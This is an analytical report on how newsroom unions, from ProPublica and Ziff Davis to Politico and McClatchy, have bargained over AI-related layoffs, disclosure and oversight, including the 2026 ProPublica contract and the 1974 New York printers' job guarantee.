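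At Future, the contract's "protection from layoffs due to AI" could mean a complete ban or something less. AP and its union signed a three-year contract in December 2023, but its terms were not public the following summer, according to Nieman Lab (2024). Earlier in 2023, the union had proposed 90 days' notice of new technology, a ban on using it to reduce or eliminate union work, and a rule keeping AI out of editorial tasks altogether, according to Poynter (2023). The union's president said management wanted to be able to use AI for the work of people who had already left. An AP spokesperson objected to that account and said the company had no plans to replace journalists with AI.

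### How Ziff Davis staff won theirs

Nieman Lab called the Ziff Davis contract the first of its kind in the NewsGuild because it protected both jobs and pay from generative AI. The union at Future had announced its own AI protection seven months earlier, so the Ziff Davis contract was first only in a narrower sense, perhaps because it also covered pay.

The Ziff Davis dispute began much as ProPublica's did. The union surveyed its members before bargaining and found that some already used AI to draft emails or get feedback on ideas. It decided to leave those uses alone and concentrate on job security, which members ranked as their main concern about AI. Managers, whose position CWA sums up as "Just Trust Us," said they had no plans for new AI tools but wanted to remain free to introduce them.

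Two events then strengthened the union's bargaining position. In May 2024, a news story reported that an old version of AdVon Commerce's website listed Ziff Davis as a client. AdVon was the company behind AI-written articles with fake bylines at Sports Illustrated and USA Today, so the report made management's assurances harder to accept. In July, 92% of the unit pledged to strike on Amazon Prime Day, when the publisher earns commissions on purchases by shoppers who click through from its product reviews. The union counted about 100 such articles for the two-day sale. The company settled the day before the sale began.

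ProPublica's union had the same level of support, 92%, but its donor-funded employer had nothing like Prime Day to lose.

Employers were still agreeing to such bans after the ProPublica strike. Just over 50 journalists at Time magazine ratified a contract on May 11, 2026, and the NewsGuild of New York listed "No layoffs due to AI" among its terms. The same local represents ProPublica's staff, whose own contract talks were then in their thirtieth month.

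### Did other nonprofits offer more than ProPublica?

Mark Olalde of the ProPublica Guild told Poynter on the day of the strike that two other nonprofit newsrooms, Grist and CalMatters, had agreed to stronger protections than ProPublica had. He was right about CalMatters, at least on AI, because its contract banned AI layoffs while ProPublica was offering only extra severance. CalMatters also agreed to just-cause protections, labels on published work produced with generative AI, and at least ten weeks' severance for anyone it laid off. Olalde did not say which of Grist's terms he meant, so his claim about Grist is difficult to confirm.

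Days after CalMatters staff ratified the contract, management announced seven layoffs. According to the NewsGuild, up to five more people would have lost their jobs if the union had not suggested other savings to management before the list was final. The union did not blame AI for the layoffs, so the ban did not protect the seven, though the contract's severance clause did help them.

Although CalMatters staff had the better AI clause, ProPublica staff had safer jobs because ProPublica had never laid anyone off. For most employees, an employer's finances matter more than its AI clause. This is as much an argument for the Guild's other demands, on seniority and the use of reserves, as against the ban.

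### Weaker forms of protection

Many contracts regulate AI without forbidding layoffs, most commonly by requiring the employer to give notice before introducing a new tool. Time must give 14 days' notice, ABC three weeks in some cases, and Politico 60 days. Slate, an online magazine whose 55 union members ratified a contract in January 2026, must give advance notice and details before introducing any generative AI tool for editorial use (WGA East, 2026).

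The employer's obligations after giving notice matter more than the length of the notice. When journalists at FT Specialist, a group of trade publications owned by the Financial Times, negotiated their first contract in 2023, the company wanted to "discuss" new technology with the union. The union held out for the word "bargain" because, as its steward David Isenberg told Poynter, an employer that only has to discuss a change can then do exactly what it had planned. The layoff ban at Ziff Davis firmly protects jobs, but staff have a fairly weak say in how their work changes because the company promises its AI committee only "an opportunity to discuss" new tools.

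ProPublica offered enhanced severance as protection against AI layoffs. CBS News 24/7, a streaming news service, agreed to the same type of protection in a contract that its 60 union members ratified six days after the ProPublica strike. WGA East (2026) announced that any current staff employee laid off because of generative AI will receive 1.5 times the usual severance. Employees there can also decline a byline or credit on work that involved AI, and CBS will cover their legal liability if they used AI in line with company policy.

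Joint committees give staff information and a place to complain. The New York Times committee for technology workers must meet twice a year if the union asks, "to discuss the potential impact" of generative AI, but it cannot stop a project. Union members won the committee after an eight-day strike, which suggests that employers strongly resist even mild terms.

The NewsGuild says training staff to use AI is another common provision, and an important one where they could be disciplined for using it wrongly. Such training would be useful at ProPublica, whose ethics code lets managers punish breaches of its AI rules.

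Labeling and human review mainly protect readers, but they also create work for people. MinnPost, a nonprofit news site in Minnesota, must have a human edit and fact-check all AI-generated content before publishing it. Ziff Davis must label AI-generated content in any publication that carries union members' bylines, and only "human beings with editing responsibilities" may direct and review it. The clause does not require these people to be union members or limit how much each can be asked to review, so one manager could approve the output of a tool that had taken over the work of several editors.

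### How common are AI clauses?

Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, told Bauder in early 2026 that 57 of the union's 283 contracts (about 20%) at US news organizations contained language on AI. The first of these dated from 2023. By July he put the number at 85 to 90, according to Axios, which would be 30% to 32% if the total was still about 283.

The number of contracts grew by around 30 in four or five months, while the first 57 took almost three years. Part of the increase may come from a difference in counting, because the earlier figure covered news organizations and the later one may include other employers. The NewsGuild also represents staff at nonprofits outside the news business. But unions had clearly made AI a routine subject of bargaining by then.

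Both figures include contracts that require only notice, a committee or a label, so neither is a count of bans on AI layoffs. A contract could also count as having AI language if that language favored the employer. In April 2024, for example, the newspaper chain Gannett sent its 25 union members in Rochester, New York, a draft contract allowing it to use AI "to generate news content". A draft from two weeks earlier had said that such content would supplement local reporting and not replace it, Digiday reported. Gannett had also added a line letting it change its ethical guidelines on AI "from time to time". The union did not sign the new draft and filed an unfair labor practice charge over the changes.

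These contracts also cover only a minority of journalists. A Pew Research Center survey cited by CJR found that about one in six journalists at US news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, while another 41% said they would join one if they could.

### The Politico arbitration

The best test of an AI clause so far took place at Politico, whose journalists share a union with those at its energy and environment publication, E&E News. Their first contract, ratified in 2024, requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's duties or "could lead to layoffs". Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

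The union filed grievances in August 2024 over two Politico products. Live Summaries used AI to write running coverage of that month's Democratic National Convention. Politico used it again for the vice presidential debate in October, after the union had complained. Capitol AI Report-Builder let subscribers to Politico's expensive professional service generate policy reports of about 500 words, with headlines and citations to Politico journalists' articles.

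Before the July 2025 hearing, the union gave examples of what had gone wrong. One summary used "criminal migrants", a phrase Politico's stylebook bars, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations*. A human editor would have been expected to catch it.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025. He found that Politico had not given the required notice or a chance to bargain over either product, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Politico had posted the summaries prominently on its home page, outside its normal publishing system and without human editing. It had also left factual errors in them uncorrected. Nobody had reviewed the Report-Builder's output either, and the reports contained "glaring errors". He accepted that AI was faster but wrote that, as Politico had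 used it, AI "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", meaning accuracy and reliability.

He did not order Politico to shut down the products. The two sides negotiated over the remedy for months before Politico agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). The Report-Builder seems to have stayed available until then, well over a year after the first grievance.

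The case shows that unions can enforce a clause on notice and human oversight, even against a product that management has already launched and sold. The union also got more than notice, because Politico chose to drop both products. It presumably could have relaunched them after giving 60 days' warning, bargaining and adding human editors. Other unions have noticed the case, and those at several McClatchy newspapers have filed grievances under their own notice clauses over an AI tool that repackages reporters' stories.

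A layoff ban would be much harder to enforce. The Politico arbitrator had to decide whether managers had notified the union and whether a person had checked the copy, and both answers were clear. The cause of a layoff is seldom as easy to establish. The Politico case also took 15 months from grievance to ruling, which is a long time to go without a salary. Politico's enhanced severance for AI layoffs is also untested. Ariel Wittenberg, who chairs the union there, told the Reuters Institute in April 2026 that the union had not seen any layoffs due to AI.

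### Why has nobody tested a layoff ban?

One reason is that unions have had few clear violations to challenge. None of the union representatives the Reuters Institute interviewed knew of a member who had been replaced by AI. Bans may also deter the most obvious cases, since a manager who knows that a clause exists is less likely to announce that software is taking over someone's job. Few disputes could mean that a ban is working or that it is too hard to enforce to be worth arguing over.

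The ban at Ziff Davis has come closest to being tested. In July 2025, a year after agreeing to it, the company laid off 23 union members, more than 15% of the unit. The cuts fell most heavily on CNET, a technology site it had bought in 2024, and included the site's copy desk, some of whose work AI can do. The union blamed greed and poor management, noted that the company had just bought five more brands, and promised to enforce the contract (Roush, 2025, *Union statement on Ziff Davis, CNET layoffs*). It did not accuse the company of replacing anyone with AI.

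The statement also mentioned "major challenges to online media traffic". If a news site lays off journalists because its readers now get their answers from another company's chatbot, AI has arguably caused the layoffs, even though the journalists' own employer never used it. The drafters of these clauses may not have considered this case. ABC's clause plainly excludes it because the clause covers only "the Company's use" of AI. The Ziff Davis clause refers to "the implementation of Generative AI technology" without saying whose, but an arbitrator would probably read it the same way.

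A ban would have worked best in a case like that of Gizmodo en Español, the Spanish edition of a technology site, where AI replaced staff more clearly than in most newsroom cuts. In August 2023 its owner, G/O Media, laid off the four-person staff and switched to AI translations, according to Poynter. A month earlier, G/O's chief executive had told Vox that the company would not use AI to replace staff. The site's union had signed its contract in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. With a clause like the one at Ziff Davis, the union would have had a strong case, because the same articles continued to appear in Spanish, produced by AI instead of the laid-off staff.

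### The printers' bargain of 1974

Newspapers have already tried a much stronger job guarantee. For most of the twentieth century, printers set newspaper type on Linotype machines, which cast each line in hot metal. In New York, these printers belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, known as "Big Six". The historian Joshua Freeman writes in *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (2000) that the union had so much control over the composing rooms that it could practically veto automation.

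The printers first won a ban on technological layoffs in 1963, after a strike and lockout that shut down the city's main papers for 114 days. The settlement strictly limited the use of punched tape to run typesetting machines, barred layoffs due to the tape, and gave the printers a share of the savings. Two years later the Newspaper Guild, as the NewsGuild was then called, struck The New York Times for 25 days to demand its own veto over new equipment, but settled without getting it.

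By 1974 computers could set type, and printers were losing their power to stop a newspaper from publishing. When printers at the Daily News began a slowdown that spring, management produced the paper without them and locked them out for 18 days. The union then negotiated an eleven-year contract with the News and the Times. The agreement, dated July 29, guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*, an entry in an online history of information technology.

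The guarantee lasted for life. A Daily News printer said in an oral history published by History Matters that it extended beyond the eleven-year contract and that he could stay as long as he wanted to work. In exchange, the publishers could automate without limit, ignore seniority when assigning and retraining printers, abolish old work rules, and leave jobs unfilled when people left. Members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*.

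In return for this freedom, the publishers kept printers on the payroll after most of their work had gone. They offered $2,500 to anyone who agreed to retire, and gave each printer a six-month paid "productivity leave" to reduce the number standing idle. For 1,785 people, those leaves added up to almost 900 years of paid time.

The Times ran 160 Linotype machines until July 2, 1978, and switched to computerized typesetting the next day. Freeman writes that the composing rooms soon became "ghost towns". The Washington Post made a similar bargain with its printers in 1974. About 20% of them took a buyout when the contract was signed, leaving roughly 800. The paper then offered more buyouts every two or three years, according to APWU (2003), a postal workers' union.

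The guarantee worked for the printers who had it. Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) found one of them still on the Times's payroll 38 years later. But the union could no longer bring young printers into the trade, and it eventually had to merge with the Communications Workers of America, the parent of ProPublica's union, to survive. The remaining newspaper unions also lost leverage once a few managers could put out a paper during a strike, and the owners of the Daily News and the New York Post were able to take a much harder line with their staff in the 1990s.

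The printers' guarantee had a practical advantage over every AI clause in the table because nobody had to prove that a computer had caused a layoff. It protected particular people whatever technology the publishers adopted. ABC's ban also protects a fixed group, the staff employed on one date, but it still requires proof of what caused a layoff.

ProPublica could have given its roughly 150 union members a guarantee of this kind for the four years of a contract, a far smaller commitment than a lifetime. That would still have been a lot to ask, because it would have ruled out layoffs after a collapse in donations as well as those caused by AI. The Guild also had less to offer in return than the printers, whose old contracts restricted automation. The publishers were willing to make large concessions to remove those restrictions, but ProPublica had no such contract and its managers were already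 using AI. The Guild also wanted more control over AI as well as protection from it, whereas the printers had given up control over automation to get job protection.

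## Is AI already costing journalists their jobs?

AI had directly replaced very few journalists when the ProPublica Guild voted in March 2026. Since then, several large publishers have cut staff while investing in AI, losing readers to it, or both. In most of these cases, AI seems to have reduced the publisher's income more than it took over the work of the staff who left. A ban on AI layoffs normally covers only layoffs caused by the employer's own use of AI, so it would not have protected most of those staff.

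### The evidence at the time of the vote

Around two-thirds of the media leaders surveyed by the Reuters Institute said they had not cut any jobs because of AI. The survey covered 280 leaders in 51 countries, according to *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations.

The result counts managers, so one whose company had cut 200 jobs because of AI would count the same as one whose company had cut a single job. Each manager also had to decide what "due to AI" meant. Some of the remaining third may have been unsure rather than reporting cuts. The figure is also worldwide and may not describe American newsrooms well.

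The institute interviewed four union representatives from the United States, Greece and the Philippines in spring 2026, and none reported a member being replaced by AI. But the Philippine representative, who also manages a newsroom, said media owners were looking at how many people they could let go because AI could do their work. Four interviews cannot show how common replacement was, but union officials are among the people most likely to hear about it. The institute wrote that the picture "might be starting to change" and pointed to the buyouts at AP.

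### The Associated Press buyouts

The Associated Press (AP) offered buyouts to more than 120 US staff, by the union's count, on April 6, 2026, two days before the ProPublica strike. Julie Pace, AP's executive editor, said it wanted to reduce its global news staff by less than 5% as it moved away from newspapers and toward video (Bauder and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists*).

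Big newspaper companies once supplied most of AP's revenue but now supply 10%. AP's newspaper revenue had fallen by 25% in four years, while its revenue from technology companies had tripled. AP licenses part of its archive to OpenAI and supplies news to Google's Gemini chatbot. In management's account, AI was mainly a source of income that helped make up for the lost newspaper business.

The union accused AP of getting rid of experienced staff while it chose to "flirt with artificial intelligence". It also said AP had ignored a request the week before to bargain over AI. AP had no immediate comment on that. In its statement, the union criticized AP's priorities and its failure to train people, but did not identify any journalist whose work AI had taken over.

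Some supporters went further than the union. When AP offered buyouts to at least 120 staff, *AI used against Associated Press and ProPublica journalists*, an article in the labor newspaper People's World, reported that they had received "layoff notices" as a result of AI. About 40 people volunteered and AP accepted them, and in May it laid off another 20, including experienced photographers, according to WTOP's *AP begins implementing layoffs of US-based journalists* (2026).

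More cuts followed that summer. The union said AP had moved 19 video producer jobs from the United States to India and had told ten photo editors they would lose their jobs later in the year, according to ABC News' *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (2026). The video producer jobs were outsourced, since people in India presumably still do the work. AP's contract implicitly forbids using AI to displace staff, but that would not have stopped AP from moving jobs abroad.

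### McClatchy's AI tool

McClatchy publishes 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, including the Miami Herald, The Sacramento Bee and The Kansas City Star. The investment firm Chatham Asset Management bought it for $312 million in 2020, after its previous owners declared bankruptcy. *McClatchy’s Machine Mindset* (Korach, 2026) reports that McClatchy closed its Washington bureau and its real-time news operation in November 2025.

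McClatchy had also begun trying out AI on its reporters' work without telling them. Staff at The News Tribune in Tacoma, Washington, discovered that their own website had published a subtly reworded copy of their story about a golden retriever in a motorcycle sidecar. The new version was meant to appeal to readers outside the area, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026).

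Early in 2026 McClatchy introduced the Content Scaling Agent, a tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude and turns finished articles into other formats. An editor enters the web addresses of one or more McClatchy stories and chooses up to five target audiences. The tool can write a new version of 200 to 1,500 words, a bulleted summary, a script for a short video, or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google. The Herald, for example, ran a 212-word summary of a reporter's nearly 1,100-word story about a supermarket chain's customer weight scales, according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*.

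McClatchy told the Bee's union that the tool let journalists spend more time on original reporting and did not "add, change, or invent facts", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). Some reporters found that it slowed them down because they had to fix its mistakes. At a staff meeting on March 17, Eric Nelson, the vice president of local news, gave a more commercial reason for using it: "We need more stories and we need more inventory." He also warned that "defiant" journalists would fall behind.

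On March 27, more than 30 members of the Bee's union told management that they would withhold their bylines from the tool's stories, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, had said at the March 17 meeting that the company would use reporters' names unless their contract let them refuse, in which case it would use their work without credit. Nelson wanted the names because he thought they showed Google that the stories had "authority".

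Readers saw different labels depending on each paper's union contract. The Bee named an editor and disclosed the use of AI. The Herald said its versions were based on the original reporter's work. The Centre Daily Times, which had no union at the time, credited the reporter with the reporting and mentioned AI assistance.

Many of the contracts required advance notice of major new technology, normally 30 days. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that staff at the Bee learned of the tool only when an editor asked a reporter to check an AI summary of the reporter's own story. The unions at the Bee, the Herald, the Star, the Idaho Statesman and four papers in Washington State filed grievances. Their claim resembles the one that Politico's union won, but no ruling on the grievances seems to be public.

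The unions also won stronger contract terms. The Bee's contract, ratified in February, prohibits layoffs that result directly from AI. In July, staff in Idaho and Washington ratified a contract that forbids McClatchy to replace them with AI, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s Post-Layoff Future* (2026).

### The McClatchy layoffs

On September 10, about two months after the Idaho and Washington contract, McClatchy laid off more than 90 union members at 17 publications. They made up 40% of the company's NewsGuild members according to the NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026), but about 30% according to the AP report carried by ABC News.

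The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving a staff of nine, according to Mills Rodrigo. Columbia Journalism Review put the loss at 10 of 22 union members, which would leave 12. The Herald cut 28 jobs and froze four others, and its Spanish-language sister paper, El Nuevo Herald, lost all its writers. Tacoma no longer had a reporter assigned to city hall or the schools. The Charlotte Observer lost its only two investigative reporters, one of whom was also its only data reporter.

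McClatchy's management blamed the layoffs on weak demand for local news. In an internal memo, it said that consumer revenue had fallen 41% while spending on local news had stayed flat, according to *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026). Greg Farmer, the executive vice president of local news, told staff that McClatchy had kept investing in local reporters for five years and that the results now required "a different choice". An anonymous person close to the decision told The New York Times that the layoffs were not about AI.

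The NewsGuild accused McClatchy of putting its effort into replacing journalists' work with AI. In answer to a formal question from the Idaho union, the company said that an inability to pay wages was not behind the layoffs. That gave some support to the suspicion that McClatchy had chosen to cut reporters rather than been forced to, but it doesn't prove the company was doing well. Under US labor law, an employer that claims in bargaining that it cannot afford something may have to show the union its books, so lawyers usually advise companies to avoid the claim.

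The Content Scaling Agent could not have done most of the jobs that disappeared, because it needs a published story to work from and cannot attend a council meeting or persuade an official to hand over a document. In Tacoma, the paper had nobody assigned to city hall, and software did not take over the coverage. AI may still have contributed if McClatchy cut reporters partly to pay for its new tools and websites, but nobody outside the company can easily show that.

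This shows another weakness in clauses that forbid *replacing* staff with AI. Bryan Clark, a Statesman columnist who lost his job in the cuts, said the union would go to arbitration if McClatchy used AI to make up for the missing journalists. Under that reading, the union has a clear case if the Statesman uses a chatbot to write its columns, but a much weaker one if the paper publishes less. Ariane Lange, a reporter at the Bee, thought the word "directly" in her contract also gave the company a lot of leeway.

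McClatchy's later plans make the union's suspicion more plausible. At an online staff meeting on November 6, executives presented "Project Catalyst", a plan to put AI agents into daily work. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said it would automate "non-core as well as core functions" and help provide cash to keep the business running, according to *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026). As part of the plan, the company has started four websites on sports, crime, travel and the outdoors, and its new lifestyle sites carry AI-generated articles. If the plan works, AI will probably eliminate more jobs at McClatchy in 2027 than it did in September 2026.

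### Losing readers to AI

Other companies' AI can also lead publishers to cut jobs. When Google's AI answers a question at the top of the results page, many people never click through to the article that supplied the answer. The publisher then shows fewer advertisements and has fewer chances to sell subscriptions.

Tony Hunter, McClatchy's chief executive, told staff that its newspapers had lost 40% of their web traffic. He attributed half of the loss to people using AI "answer engines" instead of Google and the other half to Google's own AI summaries, according to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*. The figures were rough, and McClatchy is an interested party because it is suing Google's parent company over online advertising. By November the company reported a 39% fall in visitors over the past year and a 17% fall in paid digital subscribers.

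Other publishers have lost traffic too. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites worldwide fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat in the Reuters Institute's report. The managers in the institute's survey expected to lose another 43% over three years. The Chartbeat figures don't show how much of the fall was due to AI. Google also changes how it ranks pages, and readers have been moving to video and social media.

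The clearest recent example is Business Insider, a business news site owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. On December 2, 2026, it announced that it was cutting about 25% of its workforce, its third round of cuts that year. According to *Business Insider to cut a quarter of staff* (Tilo, 2026), chief executive Christian Baesler told staff that search and social media were sending less reliable traffic and that AI "answers more and more questions directly". The company had already cut 8% of its workforce in 2024 and about 21% in 2025. With no hiring in between, those three reductions alone would leave roughly 55 of every 100 jobs.

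Baesler named AI as one reason for the company's troubles, but he did not say it would do the departing journalists' work. It is less clear whether AI is replacing staff on the product and engineering teams, which lost 20 jobs in September. Baesler now wants those teams to adopt "an AI-native way of working".

### Why nobody has a good count

Nobody can directly measure how many journalism jobs AI has eliminated, because nobody can observe how many people each newsroom would have employed without it. Researchers and unions have to rely on the reasons employers give for job cuts, and employers have motives both to overstate and to understate AI's role.

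A company can attribute layoffs to AI to make them look strategic, especially if investors would otherwise see them as a sign of falling sales. It can also play down AI's role to avoid bad publicity, or to avoid a union grievance if its contract bans AI layoffs. McClatchy's executives warned staff in one meeting that their jobs could disappear if they didn't accept AI-written articles, yet someone close to the company's leadership denied that AI was behind the September cuts. Unions have a reason to emphasize AI, because a dispute over AI attracts more public sympathy than one over a shrinking budget.

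Jobs that stay empty are even harder to count. The four frozen positions at the Herald became public only because an anonymous source mentioned them. If a newsroom stops hiring people to write summaries because software writes them, nobody loses a job and the newsroom announces nothing. New jobs also complicate the count. The Plain Dealer in Cleveland hired an "AI rewrite specialist" to turn reporters' material into articles with a chatbot and then check the facts, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). The Herald hired an "AI-assisted reporter" in 2025, but an employee there told Mills Rodrigo that the reporter now just covers real estate.

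Existing counts do not show how many journalists have lost their jobs to AI. *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of announced cuts in Britain and the United States, published by the trade publication Press Gazette. The list is good evidence that newsrooms are shrinking, but the reason for a cut is seldom clear from its announcement. For the whole US economy, People's World reported a Goldman Sachs estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 AI layoffs a month in 2025 and a forecast of 16,000 a month in 2026. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so even 16,000 would be about 1% of the total. The estimate is secondhand and does not separate out journalists.

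Since March 2025, New York State has asked larger employers, on the form they must file before a mass layoff, whether automation was a reason for it. Employers reportedly almost never ticked that box in the first year. This is weak evidence that AI didn't cause layoffs, because the state relies on each employer's own explanation. A company whose contract bans AI layoffs would give its union evidence by ticking the box. A publisher that laid off staff after losing its readers to chatbots could honestly leave it blank.

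The form also misses small cuts, because employers generally have to file it only when a layoff affects at least 25 people at one site. If ProPublica replaced four copy editors with software, the state's data would not show it.

### What this means for ProPublica

ProPublica has used AI to examine grants that a Republican senator had flagged as "woke", to transcribe large numbers of recordings and to look for connections in documents. It has also hired AI fellows to explore uses in its news applications and its work with readers. These uses mostly help reporters get through more material, and nothing suggests that anyone at ProPublica has lost a job because of them.

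Investigative reporters are probably among the people in the unit least likely to lose their jobs to AI. Much of their work is finding sources, winning their trust and judging whether documents are genuine. Software can search the documents, but a reporter still has to call the officials named in them.

The Guild also represents people whose work is easier to automate, such as copy editors. Staff who turn investigations into newsletters, social media posts or video scripts do roughly what McClatchy built its tool to do. Developers could face changes like those at Business Insider. Fundraisers and communications staff spend part of their time drafting appeals, applications and press releases, although large donors will probably still want to talk to a person. Automating part of a job does not have to eliminate it. The editor in Cleveland hoped reporters would use the time they saved to gather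 more information.

McClatchy's investigative reporters lost their jobs because management decided that subscribers would not pay enough for their work. That is less likely at ProPublica, where donors pay for investigations. If ProPublica needed to save money, it would have a stronger reason to automate supporting jobs and keep the reporters. A ban on AI layoffs would therefore have been more useful to a copy editor or a developer than to many of the reporters who publicly argued for it.

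ProPublica is also less exposed to falling search traffic because it depends on donations. But many of its smaller donors presumably discovered it by reading it, so if fewer people visit the site, fewer may eventually give.

ProPublica's history of no layoffs, which management could cite, is weaker evidence of job security than it seems. If the chance of layoffs had been 5% in every year since 2008, ProPublica would still have had about a 40% chance of going 18 years without any. The same annual risk would mean almost a one-in-five chance of layoffs during a four-year contract. The Texas Tribune had also never had layoffs until 2023.

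The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same. ProPublica was growing during those years, and for most of them no software could edit an article or write a usable newsletter, so its managers never had to decide whether to keep paying people for work a program could do.

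## What did the July 2026 contract settle, and what have other newsrooms agreed since?

The contract that ProPublica's staff ratified on July 31, 2026, gave them just-cause protection, raises of at least 13% and a requirement that ProPublica keep an AI policy. It almost certainly did not ban AI layoffs. Newsroom unions at Reuters, in Maine and in Skagit County, Washington, have announced deals since then, but none is known to have won such a ban. The unions at The New York Times and The Seattle Times were still fighting over AI in September.

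### The demands and the results

Neither side seems to have published the contract, and ProPublica's management does not appear to have commented on its terms. The results below come from the highlights The NewsGuild published after the vote.

| Demand | Result | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause for discipline and dismissal | Won, with due process and union representation | The exact wording |
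| Seniority in layoffs | Not listed; laid-off members get priority for job openings for 14 months | Whether length of service counts at all |
| Use of reserves before job cuts | Not listed | Whether management put its earlier promise in writing |
| Ban on AI layoffs | Not listed | Little; a ban would have been the union's main news |
| Enhanced severance after AI layoffs (management's counteroffer) | Not listed | Whether the offer survived, and how much it was worth |
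| Disclosure of AI use and human involvement | Won in general terms | What ProPublica must disclose, and what a human must do |
| A say over AI tools | An AI committee that includes union members | Whether it can delay or stop a tool |
| Right to refuse a faulty tool | Not listed | Whether just cause would protect someone who refused |
| Pay | Raises of 13% to 24% over four years; salaries start at $75,000 | Who gets which raise |

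The union listed only highlights, so the contract may contain other terms, but a ban on AI layoffs is probably not among them. Unions advertise such bans, as the same New York local did when it listed one among its gains at Time magazine in May. The Guild would very likely have mentioned winning a demand it had gone on strike for.

It is harder to tell whether the contract includes enhanced severance. Management had offered it before the strike in place of the ban, so it may well be included, and the Guild had little reason to celebrate it.

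The Guild also won some terms outside its main demands. Members have to work in the office only two days a week, though management can raise that to three in September 2029. The contract also locks in health insurance that the union expects will save members with dependents thousands of dollars a year.

### Do the raises keep up with prices?

The contract's raises of 13% to 24% over four years work out to about 3.1% to 5.5% a year, compounded.

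The Guild had asked for raises that matched the cost of living. In November 2026, the NewsGuild of New York put national inflation at nearly 4%. Four years of 4% inflation would raise prices by 17%. After that, the smallest raise would leave a member with about 3% less buying power, and the largest with about 6% more. At 2% inflation, even the smallest raise would increase buying power.

About 15% of the unit (22 or 23 people) will get individual raises, including local reporters and business-side employees, as the Guild had wanted. It isn't clear whether these raises are part of the 13% to 24% or come on top of it.

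### Can ProPublica rewrite its AI policy?

The contract requires ProPublica to maintain an AI policy that includes a commitment to transparency and to human involvement "in the implementation of any AI tools". ProPublica can probably rewrite most of the policy. Management had already made similar promises in the principles it published in March, but it can no longer drop them on its own, and the union can presumably take a breach to arbitration.

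As the union describes it, the contract requires management to have an AI policy, but not necessarily to keep the one from March. Management might therefore be free to loosen its rule on AI-generated images, for example, as long as it told readers what it was doing and kept people involved. It would probably have to bargain with the Guild before adding new grounds for discipline, unless the Guild waived that right in the contract.

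On September 4, five weeks after ProPublica's staff ratified their contract, journalists at three local papers in Skagit County ratified one with more explicit wording. The owner, Adams MultiMedia, must notify them of any change to its AI rules and negotiate over the effects if the union asks (Fletcher, 2026, *Skagit News Workers settle for deal*). It can still change the rules at any time. Cameron Martinez, a reporter at the Skagit Valley Herald, called this a good compromise but "not like the real solid ruling that I was hoping for". ProPublica's staff may have a similar right to notice, or they may have to rely on the committee to find out about changes.

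The phrase "human involvement" could also cause arguments. It might mean that a person must check whatever an AI tool produces, or only that people must help choose and set up the tool, which is true of nearly all software. The stricter meaning would preserve some work for editors, though not necessarily for as many as before.

### Can the AI committee block anything?

The union says bargaining unit members will "have a say" on the committee in issues related to technology, which could mean anything from a vote to a regular meeting. Joint committees at other news organizations mostly discuss and advise, and the Guild would probably have announced a veto if it had won one.

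Even without a veto, the committee could give the union evidence for a later grievance. That depends on whether managers must bring tools to the committee before buying them, and on how much they must reveal.

### What could a laid-off member still claim?

If ProPublica bought an editing program in 2028 and laid off a copy editor whose work the program could do, the editor would go on the recall list for 14 months. The NewsGuild calls this one of the longest recall periods in the industry.

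The just-cause clause would probably not protect the copy editor's job unless the layoff were a disguised firing. If a manager had complained about the copy editor's work in March, eliminated the job in April and hired someone else to do it in June, an arbitrator might well order ProPublica to reinstate the copy editor.

The union could also use the AI commitments to file a grievance, much like the one Politico's union won, if the program's edits were published without human review. Winning might force ProPublica to restore that review, but another editor could do it. Otherwise, the union could ask to bargain over the effects of the layoff, including severance, unless the contract had already settled them.

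The Guild probably can't strike until 2030, because most American union contracts forbid strikes while they are in force. Giving up its strongest form of leverage for that long would be a major concession for a union that expects AI to improve quickly, especially if it did not get a ban on AI layoffs in return.

### What did the strike achieve?

The clearest change after the strike was on AI. CJR reported that three weeks after the walkout, management was still refusing to put explicit AI guarantees in the contract. Three months later, management had agreed to include at least two, on transparency and human involvement. They were modest, since ProPublica had already adopted both as policy.

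Management had apparently offered some form of just cause by the day of the strike, so if pressure caused that change, it came from the strike pledge or the vote. Management's earlier offers on pay, health insurance and recall are not public, so how much they improved is unknown.

The union credits its campaign for the contract. "It took a major fight to earn the fair contract that we deserve," said Mark Olalde of the bargaining committee. Olalde took part in the talks and knows what management offered before and after the strike, but he also had a reason to tell members that it had worked. The timing fits his account, but there are other possible explanations. Negotiators often leave the hardest issues until last and then settle them quickly, and the Guild had apparently dropped its demand for the ban by the end.

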